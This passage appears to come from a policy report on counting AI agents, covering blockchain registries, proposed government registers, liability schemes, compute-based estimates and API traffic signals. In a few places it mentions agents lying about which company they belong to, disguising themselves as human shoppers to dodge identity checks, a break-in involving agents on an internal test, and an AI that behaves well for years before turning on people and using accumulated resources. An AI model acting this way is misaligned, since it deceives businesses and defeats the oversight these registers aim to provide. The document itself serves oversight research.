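By May, 53% of entries on Ethereum and 37% on Base had always been blank, meaning they had never pointed to a file. People who fill in a blank entry nearly always do so within a day, so most of the rest will probably stay blank. Other entries list services that don't respond. ASPERN tried to contact 2,579 of the computers listed as agents' hosts, and 683 answered.

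A forum study by OB-David, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, classed about 95% of Ethereum's agents as "zombies" because they had no recorded clients. Some of these agents may still be in use, since most of what agents do never appears on a blockchain. Ratings would be a poor way to filter out unused agents, because Xiong and colleagues judged that 90.6% of reviewers on Base were part of coordinated fake activity.

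Duplicates arise even when everyone is honest. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* allows an agent to have several registrations. The developer behind *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link such entries, has one agent registered on three chains. It has three ID numbers and three sets of ratings, and nothing on any chain proves that they belong to the same agent. Owners can list an agent's other registrations in its registration file, but nobody verifies these entries.

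Mass registration probably inflates the total far more. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, nearly half the chain's total in May. On BNB Chain, two templates accounted for 85% of the usable descriptions, but a regulator looking only for bulk transactions would have missed this because the chain had almost no batches. Across the three chains, 98,702 usable descriptions contained only 14,530 different texts, and some of them did not describe an agent at all.

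The likely motive is money, because crypto projects sometimes give free tokens to early users. *Platform Building with Fake Users* (2024) describes how people prepare for these "airdrops" by opening many accounts, which the projects only partly succeed in screening out. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses had registered about 1.2 agents each by September, which *Web3 x AI Agents* describes as consistent with this practice. By contrast, 54 addresses on Avalanche, a smaller chain, averaged 33.5 agents each. Some of those agents may be genuine, since a company can own many.

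Finally, most agents aren't there. Microsoft's registry alone is many times larger, and the insurer's claims agents have no reason to appear on a public blockchain. The errors therefore run in both directions, and the total is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Correcting it would require three more numbers:

actual agents = entries × share that are live ÷ (entries per live agent × coverage)

The register had 530,266 entries in September. If about 7% of them were live, as in May, that gives about 37,000 live entries. If each agent has 1.2 entries on average, those entries represent about 31,000 agents. The register contains no information about what share of all agents it covers. If it covers 1%, the real population is about 3.1 million, and if it covers 0.1%, it is about 31 million.

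### Hardware, fees and proof of a human owner

The usual remedies for false identities make registration harder. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes tying each identity to a security chip or physical security key that contains a cryptographic key nobody can copy. The registry would check whether it had already enrolled the device, so creating a thousand false identities would require a thousand devices.

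This would make mass registration expensive and catch some duplicates, but the count would then depend on the hardware. An insurer with 208 agents running on one server might have one identity backed by a chip. Agents in cloud services often have no chip of their own, and Drake would admit them at a lower level of trust, where the limit no longer applies. Drake also makes identities permanent and compares them to birth certificates. The registry can disable a lost or compromised device, but the identity stays on record, so inactive entries would accumulate.

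Registration fees are a simpler filter. Ethereum is by far the most expensive of the 16 chains to register on, yet it had the third-highest total in September, at about 4.5 entries per address. The high cost may have slowed registration without limiting it to genuine agents. *Web3 x AI Agents* argues that fees don't work against a few addresses that each register dozens of agents, but that seems too strong, because a bulk registrant pays the same fee per entry as anyone else. A better objection is that a fee high enough to deter someone hoping for free tokens may also deter a hobbyist with a real agent. An annual renewal fee would at least help with dead entries, because few people would keep paying for an agent they had forgotten.

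Requiring proof of a human owner would stop one person from posing as thousands of owners. Concordium's *CIS-8004*, a compatible standard on another blockchain, adds a layer of verified identity, and a government that issued identifiers could verify owners too. The register would then be a fairly good list of the people responsible for agents. It would be no better as a count of agents, because a verified owner could still register nonexistent agents or fail to register real ones. A cap on entries per person would limit false registration, but it would also exclude honest companies with large fleets.

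Entry requirements don't bring in agents whose owners prefer not to register, and stricter requirements probably keep more agents out, so owners need a reason to join. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that banks and telephone companies could provide one by slowing down or refusing agents without identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still lists where to require identifiers and whether to keep a registry of them as open research questions. If every bank could tell agents from human customers and refused large payments from unidentified agents, the banks' records would cover nearly all agents that make large payments, but not agents that only read email.

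## Government registers of AI agents, planned and in use

A government can put more pressure on owners to register their agents than a bank can, because it can make registration a legal duty. Several governments have announced something that sounds like a register of agents. The plans differ in what is registered, who has to register it, what happens to anyone who doesn't, and whether the number of entries would match the number of agents.

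### China

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator, planning commission and industry ministry issued a policy on agents called the Implementation Opinions. One of the policy's aims, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, is to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms". These platforms would give agents digital identities, let people search for them, and hold information about each agent's developer, interfaces and compliance certificates.

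That item sets no deadline, penalty or requirement to register. The policy is stricter for sensitive sectors and key industries, where the internet regulator and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses of agents to allow. They can also require companies to file details of a product, test it and recall it. For everyday uses such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A hospital might therefore have to file details of an agent that diagnoses patients, while a company whose agent books meeting rooms probably would not. The official summary, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the document guidelines and mentions no duty to register.

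The "digital ID cards" for AI agents in China that Cao reported on in June come from eight national standards, which cover identity codes and how agents find and call one another. 马, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, describes these as technical guidance documents, and companies don't have to follow them unless another rule requires it, though news coverage can still give the impression that every agent in China now needs an official identity. Binding rules took effect on 15 July, but they apply to AI services that imitate human interaction, not to agents in general. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom humanlike agents in their apps before those rules began.

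The industry ministry went further on 6 November, in a notice about phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), these devices must pass tests of how the agent works with the device as part of the approval telecoms equipment needs to join the network. A manufacturer that later makes a major change must report it and submit the device for testing. The notice also says agents on these devices should have a unique identity code, with the June standards as the reference. This wording is softer than the wording on tests, but it is a first step towards making voluntary guidance a condition of sale.

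The approvals would be a poor count of agents. Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* reported that the first such phone received approval in late August and four more on 29 September. Those five approvals could cover millions of handsets, each with its own assistant. The identity codes might give a better figure, but only if every installed copy gets its own. If one code covers the whole product, a hundred million phones would add one to the total. The notice does not cover agents that companies run on their own servers.

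One idea in the Opinions, exploring "monitoring and evaluation indicators" for a future network of cooperating agents, could lead to official statistics. The policy does not specify what these indicators would measure.

### Estonia

Estonia's plan is mainly about letting people delegate limited powers to AI agents. On 17 June 2026 an advisory board that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had set up agreed to develop "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The government is concerned that people may otherwise have to give an AI assistant access to all of their rights, services and data. If the agent had its own identity, a person could let it view their tax records but not change them, or make payments only up to a fixed sum.

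The October draft allows each individual to register only one agent and excludes companies at first, so the register's total would be the number of people who had signed up. Someone who used five agents would add only one to the total. The excluded companies presumably run far more agents than the individuals who can register.

The June announcement includes no penalty for using an unregistered agent. The pressure to register would come from public services, which could turn away an agent that can't show whom it represents. The services aren't ready to do this yet. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate €1 million project to work out how a public service should check an agent's authority. The project runs until April 2028, and in late October 2026 the agency had not set a date for consulting suppliers.

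The project treats reading information, taking an action and obtaining a signature separately, so permission to fetch a document does not imply permission to submit one. It will also assess whether existing systems can supply the information that services need about agents and the people responsible for them. Estonia has had electronic identity cards and a way to record who may represent whom for years, so it may only need to add a few fields to an existing database rather than create a new register.

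### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It is largely a competition bill. It would give consumers the right to have an agent of their choice use large online platforms for them, and bar the platforms from shutting out rival companies' agents. In return, the agents would have to act in the user's interest and protect the user's data, and their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

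The proposed FTC registry would list companies and people, although *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, calls it a registry for trusted AI agents. The June discussion draft of the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) places the duty to register on an agent's provider. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the introduced version of the bill the same way.

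Under the draft, a large platform is one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The FTC could let a provider register by declaring that it meets the terms, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties, and a platform could refuse an agent whose provider hadn't registered. Violations would count as breaches of an FTC rule, and the FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. An agent would need the user's specific permission to pass its authority to another company's agent, which would then have the same duties.

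Counting the entries in this register would give the number of providers, because a company with ten million agents would have one entry. Under the draft, a person who runs an agent only for themselves is also a provider. A total of 40,000 could therefore be almost all hobbyists, with Google and Amazon adding one entry each.

Many agents would not need a registered provider. The insurer's claims agents, for example, deal with garages and policyholders, not with giant consumer platforms. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. Warner cited the Hugging Face break-in when presenting the bill, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to register because of the agents involved, which were working on an internal test and not for any consumer.

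The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to change there. It does not settle who bears the loss when a registered agent makes a mistake. If an agent misreads "a good hotel in New York" and books something far too expensive, for example, the loss could fall on the traveller, the hotel, the platform or the provider.

### The European Union's database of high-risk systems

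The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires registration of some AI systems, although it wasn't designed with agents in mind. It lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. Before selling a system for most of these uses, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database. Public authorities that use such systems must also register. The public can read most of the database, but entries for policing, migration and border control go in a restricted section. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

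The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for the uses on this list to 2 December 2027.

Whether an agent belongs in the database depends on its purpose, not on how independently it acts. An agent that shortlists job applicants would need an entry. The insurer's motor-claims agent would not, because the Act's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. If 5,000 employers used the same recruitment agent, the provider would make one entry. The required information also doesn't distinguish agents from other AI systems, so the total would be the number of high-risk products, an unknown share of which are agents.

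Unlike the blockchain registers, the database requires each entry to show whether the system is still on the market, no longer on sale or recalled. A provider that lets this go out of date can be penalised, which should keep the number of dead entries fairly low.

### Governments' own agents

A government is most likely to get a complete list of agents when the agents are its own. It employs the people who use them, controls the networks they run on, and can cut off any agent that isn't on the list. One example is the register of agents for public officers at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. American intelligence agencies are trying to gain similar control. Doug Cossa's office had paid for a shared identity service and planned to begin trials in autumn 2026, according to PYMNTS. Cossa wants an agent's identity to determine what it may do, so an agent without a record would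 get no access.

Such a list could be nearly complete and still be hard to interpret. Microsoft has similar control over its own systems, and most of the 500,000 agents it found there seemed to do very little. It would also say nothing about agents in the rest of the economy, which the other schemes cover only in part:

| Scheme | What goes on the list | Who must register | If they don't | What the total would count |
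|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Opinions (guidelines) | Agents, on platforms not yet built | Nobody in general, but regulators can require filing in sensitive sectors | Depends on the sector | Unclear |
| China's device approvals | Phones, tablets and wearables with an agent installed | Manufacturers | No network approval | Device models |
| Estonia's AI ID codes (draft) | One agent per person | Nobody | No official identity for the agent | People who sign up |
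| S. 5051 (in committee) | Providers of consumer agents | Providers that want access to large platforms | Refusal by platforms, FTC penalties | Providers |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | High-risk AI systems | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | Fines | High-risk products |

### Werbach's three tiers

Legal scholars have proposed more ambitious registers. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments have focused too much on which rules to impose on AI and too little on the institutions that make rules workable, such as registration systems for autonomous agents. Supporters of a register disagree mainly over whether to reward people for joining or punish them for staying out.

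*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration, with rewards for owners who register their agents. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can at least refer to it. Standard registration makes the agent a recognised legal object with defined attributes, somewhat as incorporation turns a group of investors into a company. In return, the owner receives legal protections, mainly limited liability, which means they can lose what they put into the venture but not their personal assets. A court could still make the owner pay personally in cases of abuse, as it sometimes does with companies. Full registration adds a surety bond to pay claims and a contract, readable by both people and software, that sets out how to resolve disputes.

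Werbach expects insurance to sustain the registration system. Insurers can't easily price an agent's risk if they don't know what it is, who runs it or what similar agents have done. A register would give them that information. Cheaper insurance would then attract more registrants, whose records would improve the pricing. If he is right, the government would not need to make registration compulsory.

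Limited liability gives owners a reason to register, but that reason is weakest for the people a regulator most wants to reach. A company with a head office and a legal department might register a large fleet to protect itself, but a fraudster who expects never to be found gains nothing from a cap on damages and takes a risk by giving a name. The cap also leaves some victims' losses unpaid. The bond covers these losses only in the top tier, and only up to its value.

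Werbach would run the register on a blockchain. Its bottom tier could end up with many blank entries, like those Xiong and colleagues found under ERC-8004. A bond would deter empty entries but encourage undercounting. Suppose the bond were $5,000 per agent. The insurer would have to post about $1 million to cover the 208 instances it runs on average, $60,000 to cover its twelve set-ups, or $5,000 if it could register the whole system as one agent. Like any other registrant, it would prefer the last option. The tier with the most trustworthy entries would therefore tend to have the largest undercount.

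An identifier alone also does not give a court the information it needs. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical systems can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to grant the permission. They propose registering each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or organisation, with machine-readable terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. This would require much more than Werbach's basic tier, and they list testing it in practice as an open question.

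### The A-corp registry

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would make registration compulsory through algorithmic corporations, or A-corps, which AIs would run for human owners. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), their short restatement of the idea, compares it to the original purpose of the corporation, which was to give a sprawling business a registered name and assets that a court could reach.

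The registry would record each A-corp, its owners and the public keys of the AIs that manage it. To buy stock for a warehouse, an agent would send the supplier a signed credential, which the supplier's software would check against the registry in a fraction of a second. The registry could also publish limits on what each agent may do. One agent might be allowed to spend up to $10,000 in a particular market until the end of the year, and a larger order would fail. This would improve on dealing with a human employee, whose real authority may depend on a private conversation with the boss.

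Arbel and colleagues expect some owners to register without being forced, because lenders and suppliers will prefer customers they can sue. They give four reasons why this won't be enough:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, so there was no moment at which to insist on a registered one.
- An agent that wants to avoid responsibility can lie about which company it belongs to.
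- Some customers want anonymity as much as the agent does, such as money launderers and buyers of illegal goods.
- An honest business may prefer not to look, because checks cost money and drive away custom, and nobody can blame it for something it didn't know.

They therefore propose duties on both sides of a transaction. AI agents that take economically significant actions would have to belong to a registered A-corp and show their credentials. Businesses and platforms would have to check those credentials, as banks already have to check who their customers are. The business or platform would learn which A-corp it was dealing with but not necessarily who owned it, though investigators could later get the owner's name from the registry.

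A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. Unregistered agents would lose access to legitimate financial services, and anyone who presented false credentials would face civil or criminal penalties. Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version that would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving.

The duty on businesses answers the last two of the four reasons well, since businesses could no longer choose not to ask. Its weakness is that a business first has to know that its customer is an agent. Arbel and colleagues say that people shopping for themselves would face no new identity checks, so an agent that clicks through a website the way a person does could avoid the check by not mentioning that it is an agent. A shop could prevent this by making every visitor prove that they are human, but Arbel and colleagues want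 to spare people that burden. It also seems harsh to hold a small shop jointly liable for missing disguised agents that large platforms struggle to detect. The duty would work much better for businesses that already identify every customer, such as banks, which is a good argument for starting with the lighter version.

Compulsory registration would also be of limited help to the pedestrian. She can't inspect a credential as the car approaches. If the car's operator has obeyed the law, her lawyer can use the registry to find out whom to sue, but the A-corp may have almost no money, and its human owner would be liable only if they could reasonably have prevented the accident. Werbach's bond addresses this problem more directly than registration does.

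Desai and Riedl (2026) ask how computer science can solve the problems that agents create, before anyone subjects software to rules made for humans. They argue that ordinary software engineering already handles several of these problems, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent. They point to client-server systems, in which programs have to send their requests to a central computer. If a bank's server refuses any transfer above the limit the customer has set, a badly behaved agent can't make a larger one, whether or not the agent is registered. The argument is persuasive for harms that a server can block. It is less helpful when the server's owner has no reason to block them, or when the harm has already happened and the victim needs to find someone to pay.

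Another worry is that A-corps would put property in the hands of AIs. A system that behaved well for years and then turned on people would have more resources to use against them. Even without that, AI-run companies could gradually come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that a badly motivated AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible places, and that courts can confiscate what an A-corp owns. They would deal with growing AI wealth through taxes and redistribution, and voters could keep AIs out of critical sectors. These replies depend on the state staying stronger than the companies it taxes, which people who raise the objection doubt. But a government that shared their doubts could drop the A-corp and keep the registry, by requiring ordinary, human-run companies to list their agents' keys and requiring businesses to check them.

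Foreign agents would remain a problem either way. An A-corp registered in Delaware might deal with companies in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day, so countries would have to recognise one another's registers. Arbel and colleagues think a few large economies could start alone and others would follow to keep access to those markets. Other regulations have spread this way, but the process would take years, and an agent can move to a lenient country much more easily than a factory can.

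Arbel and colleagues consider it an advantage that A-corps would work without any human knowing how many AIs each contains. Publishing individual permissions would bring the registry closer to a count, since every agent with its own authority would have its own key on file. But an agent with a key could still give most of its work to sub-agents that never deal with outsiders, and those sub-agents would need no entry.

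## Estimating the number of agents from computing capacity

Every agent has to run on somebody's chips, including the sub-agents that a company could leave off an A-corp registry. Chips are much easier to count than software, because someone has to manufacture, buy, house and power each one, while an agent can copy itself in seconds.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Compute providers are therefore a possible chokepoint where someone could check or count most agents.

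### The formula

Each chip can produce only so many tokens a second, and each running agent needs some of them. This gives a simple estimate:

agents running at once = chips × tokens per second per chip × share in use ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose a country has one million chips and each can produce 1,000 tokens a second. Together they can produce one billion tokens a second. If half of that capacity is in use, the output is 500 million tokens a second. If each agent needs 50 tokens a second, the chips are running ten million agents.

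The arithmetic is easy, but none of the four inputs is a fixed property of the hardware. Output per chip is probably the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates it for the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The calculation assumes that all of these chips run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

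A chip handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once and stores the intermediate results in memory. It then writes the answer one token at a time, fetching the stored results and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for each token. Fetching the weights takes as long for hundreds of users as for one, so serving many users together is more efficient, up to a limit. That limit is about 870 users per rack of 72 chips for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, and about 130 for requests with 25,000.

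Agents typically have long inputs, because the record of everything an agent has done so far becomes the input to its next step. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million chips, running the same model, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. At Epoch AI's assumed speed of 35 tokens a second for each user, that is enough for about 570 million, 170 million or 14 million agents.

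### How wide the range becomes

Those figures assume that every chip is busy serving users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used only about 44% of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Applying that share to the middle case gives about 75 million agents. The table starts from this estimate and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Agents running at once |
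|---|---|---|
| Chips in operation | 60% to 100% of 3.4 million | 45 to 75 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | 150 to 5,900 | 6 to 250 million |
| Share in use | 20% to 100% | 34 to 170 million |
| Tokens per second per agent | 180 to 20 | 15 to 130 million |
| All four together | Lowest to highest result | 330,000 to 1 billion |

The low figure for chips in operation reflects installation delays. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 60% to 80% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was running. Li and Bye assume the 20% share of computing power that serves paying customers.

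The combined range spans a factor of 3,000. The extremes are unlikely, since all four errors would have to be in the same direction. But uncertainty about output per chip alone leaves a range of 6 to 250 million, which is too wide to help a regulator much with planning.

The inputs also affect one another. Giving each agent a faster response lowers a chip's total output, so speed has a larger effect than the table shows. Measuring agents per chip directly avoids this problem. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 steps, adding simultaneous agents until the system misses its target. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets include 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for each agent, and each target gives a different count for the same machine.

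In early results from this benchmark, the number of agents each chip could run varied widely by chip type. Wccftech reported 57.5 agents per chip for NVIDIA's GB300 and 1.4 for its older H200. At those rates, the 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 86 million agents, while the same number of H200s could run about 2 million. A regulator who knew only the number of chips therefore could not closely estimate how many agents they could run.

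Any such ratio also goes out of date quickly. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. A regulator who updated last year's estimate using the growth in raw computing power would now underestimate the number of agents by almost half. The next generation of hardware will widen the gap. Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt on its Vera Rubin systems as on the GB300.

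Published estimates also differ in their units. Li and Bye's study, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models, counting each continuously running session as one agent. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A reader who sees "171 million agents" in one article and "700 million workers" in another may not realise that both figures refer to the same chips.

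Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI used human workers as its unit. Epoch AI divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models produced each day by the number of tokens in a human working day. That number is about 240,000 if it is based on the speed of human thought, which implies 80 million digital workers. It is between 800,000 and 8 million if it is based on the tokens GPT-5 needed to finish software tasks of known length, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

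### A ceiling, not a count

Actual use may be far below capacity. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch cites an estimate that providers process a total of about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. If there are 25 input tokens for every output token, that is about 190 million output tokens a second, or 5.5 million sessions at 35 tokens a second each. The NVIDIA chips in the table could have served about 170 million sessions. The comparison is rough, because many models in use are larger than Kimi K2.6 and need more computing power per token. Demand has also been growing about tenfold a year, so the gap has probably narrowed since the study appeared in May.

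Revenue provides another check. If a fifth of the computing power in Li and Bye's forecast served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Li and Bye expect the leading developers' revenue to reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold each year. At current prices, that would pay for only 4% to 8% of the forecast computing power. But prices are falling fast, so the same money will buy many more agents by then.

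The formula also does not distinguish agents from anything else that runs on the chips. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply. The rest went to other language models and to uses such as image generation, biology and the recommender systems that determine what people see on Instagram.

Even among language models, traffic is a poor guide to the number of agents. Agent work now dominates that traffic, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). But Koparkar cites data showing that agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If people sent 15 chat requests for every agent task, agents would account for half of the tokens. Agents could therefore dominate the traffic while making up less than a tenth of the requests.

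The ceiling applies only to a stated model and speed, and Li and Bye's figure for a cheaper model is much higher. It also covers only agents producing text at that moment. An agent waiting for a slow website or its user's approval needs almost no chip time. If agents spent nine tenths of their time waiting, the same chips could keep roughly ten times as many tasks open, provided there was somewhere to store their records.

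Regulators can still use a ceiling to identify impossible claims. If a company announced that a billion agents had run on frontier models at the same time this year, a regulator could safely reject the claim, because even the chips shipped through 2027 could not support that many. The regulator could not reject a claim of ten million on these grounds.

### What compute providers can see

Cloud companies keep billing records that show who pays, which chips each customer rents, how many, for how long and in which data centre. The companies can also measure how much data enters and leaves the rented machines and how much electricity the machines use. These records are enough to calculate, with the formula, the maximum number of agents each customer could be running.

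A regulator cannot tell from a company's computing capacity how many agents it is running, what they are doing or for whom. At the GB300 rate, the insurer's 208 agents would need four chips, but the same chips might equally be serving a chatbot or searching old documents.

The software that serves the model produces better clues. Coding agents typically resend a long record with a little added each time, and get back short commands. They also start sub-agents in bursts. Whoever runs that software can recognise the pattern from the sizes and timing of requests without reading them. But a person who uploads a long contract and asks twenty short questions about it produces much the same pattern. A cloud company that only rents out the machine may not see individual requests. It could find out whether its customers are running agents by reading their data, but that would be the surveillance that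 many people fear from agent monitoring.

The cloud company's customer is often not the agent's deployer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. If the insurer uses Claude, the cloud company has an account for Anthropic but not for the insurer, whose requests would appear only in Anthropic's usage records.

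The cloud company's records add the most information when a customer rents chips directly and runs an open-weight model on them, because no model company is involved in running it. Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could be important partners in overseeing large deployments of this kind.

### Know-your-customer rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending banks' know-your-customer duty to companies that rent out AI chips. Providers would check the identity of customers who use more than a threshold amount of computing power and report high-risk ones to the government. The threshold would change with the technology so that it covered the development of the most advanced models but not ordinary customers' work. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, since a provider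 can cut off a customer's access at any time, while chips are hard to take back once sold.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed rules along these lines that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department apply export controls to foreigners who use restricted American chips through the cloud.

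California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, that would have made operators of large computing clusters identify any customer, foreign or not, who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but cloud companies don't have to report their customers.

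These measures mostly concern training or access to restricted chips, and a threshold designed for training would miss nearly all agents. SB 1047's threshold was 10²⁶ calculations, which would take about 8,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running for a year at typical efficiency. Running a thousand agents takes about 18 GB300 chips. Training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips, usually in one place, but agents can run anywhere. Someone with a million agents could rent chips from fifty providers and stay below the threshold at each.

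A regulator could lower the threshold to cover anyone who rents a single chip. The resulting list of people and firms with the means to run agents would help an investigator who had traced an attack to a rented server find out who was paying for it. But the list would not show how many agents were running, and most of the customers on it would probably be using their chips for something else.

A more modest request would be for cloud companies to report the total hours they had rented out for each type of chip, broken down by industry and country. These totals would replace the formula's guesses about chips in operation with real figures, though its other inputs would remain guesses. The companies would not have to name any customers.

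### Private machines and foreign chips

These estimates do not cover agents that run on their owners' hardware. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anyone willing to wait that long can get similar capabilities without an account at a model company.

Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory, so an agent built on it needs a powerful server. Many firms have one, and smaller models that run on home computers are improving quickly. Ten million home computers with one agent each would run as many agents as the million data-centre chips in the first example, and no cloud company would have a record of them.

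There seems to be no published estimate of how much AI use happens on private machines. The 29% of computing power that the five largest cloud and internet companies don't own can't be used instead, because much of it belongs to smaller cloud companies and AI developers, and the underlying data cover chips bought by major organisations, not laptops. The share of agents on private hardware could be 2% or 20%, which would change the correct total. That share may also be higher among the agents a regulator most wants to find, since someone planning a fraud has reason to avoid a cloud company that checks identities.

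Another problem is that an agent can act in one country and run on chips in another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. An Estonian regulator who applied the formula to chips in Estonia would get a tiny number, even if every Estonian had an agent. An American regulator would get a very large number that included agents working for people all over the world.

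Official records of where chips are can also be wrong. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 100,000 chips. If they performed like H200s, they could run about 140,000 agents. The owners of the data centres housing them would have a strong incentive not to answer a regulator's questions.

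## Counting agents through APIs, tools and web traffic

Companies that handle agents' requests have better evidence for counting agents than chip counts provide, because an agent can leave a record with every outside service it uses. Chip counts can't separate agents from the other software running on the chips.

Suppose the insurer's motor-claims agent has to price the repair of a dented door. Its software sends the claim to a model company, along with the agent's instructions and a list of its tools. The model replies with a request to look up the price of a new door. The software looks it up, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. If the job takes twelve of these rounds, the model company logs twelve requests, each with the insurer's account, the time and the number of tokens. The log doesn't have to show that the requests belong to the same job.

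The agent looks up parts three times. If the parts tool runs on its provider's server, the provider logs three calls. But the insurer may have downloaded the tool as an MCP server (a program that offers tools or data to agents) and run it on its own machine. In that case, the provider logs none of the calls, and the only outside trace is the download, which may be months old.

The agent opens a garage's website in a browser to get a quote. The garage's server logs 40 requests for pages, images and scripts over two minutes, much as it would for a human customer. One job has now left twelve records at one company, three or none at another, and 40 at a third. Counting agents from these records requires deciding which ones came from agents and which belong together.

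### Telling agents from chatbots

To count agents, a model company can look for tool calls, long runs and long stretches without a human, but none of these signs is reliable on its own.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. (A turn is everything the system does in response to one message.) A company that counted every turn with a tool call as agent use would leave out about 40% of Codex turns and include more than a fifth of ChatGPT turns. Some of those ChatGPT turns would be real agent work, and others would be ordinary answers that needed one web search. They might make up most of the total, since far more people use ChatGPT. For example, if Codex accounted for 5% of all turns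 across the two products, about 87% of the turns with tool calls would come from ChatGPT.

Run length is no better for identifying agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a chatbot can take that long to answer a hard question. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. A ten-minute cut-off would find the agents that work alone for longest, but it would miss more than half of the turns taken by a product that is plainly an agent.

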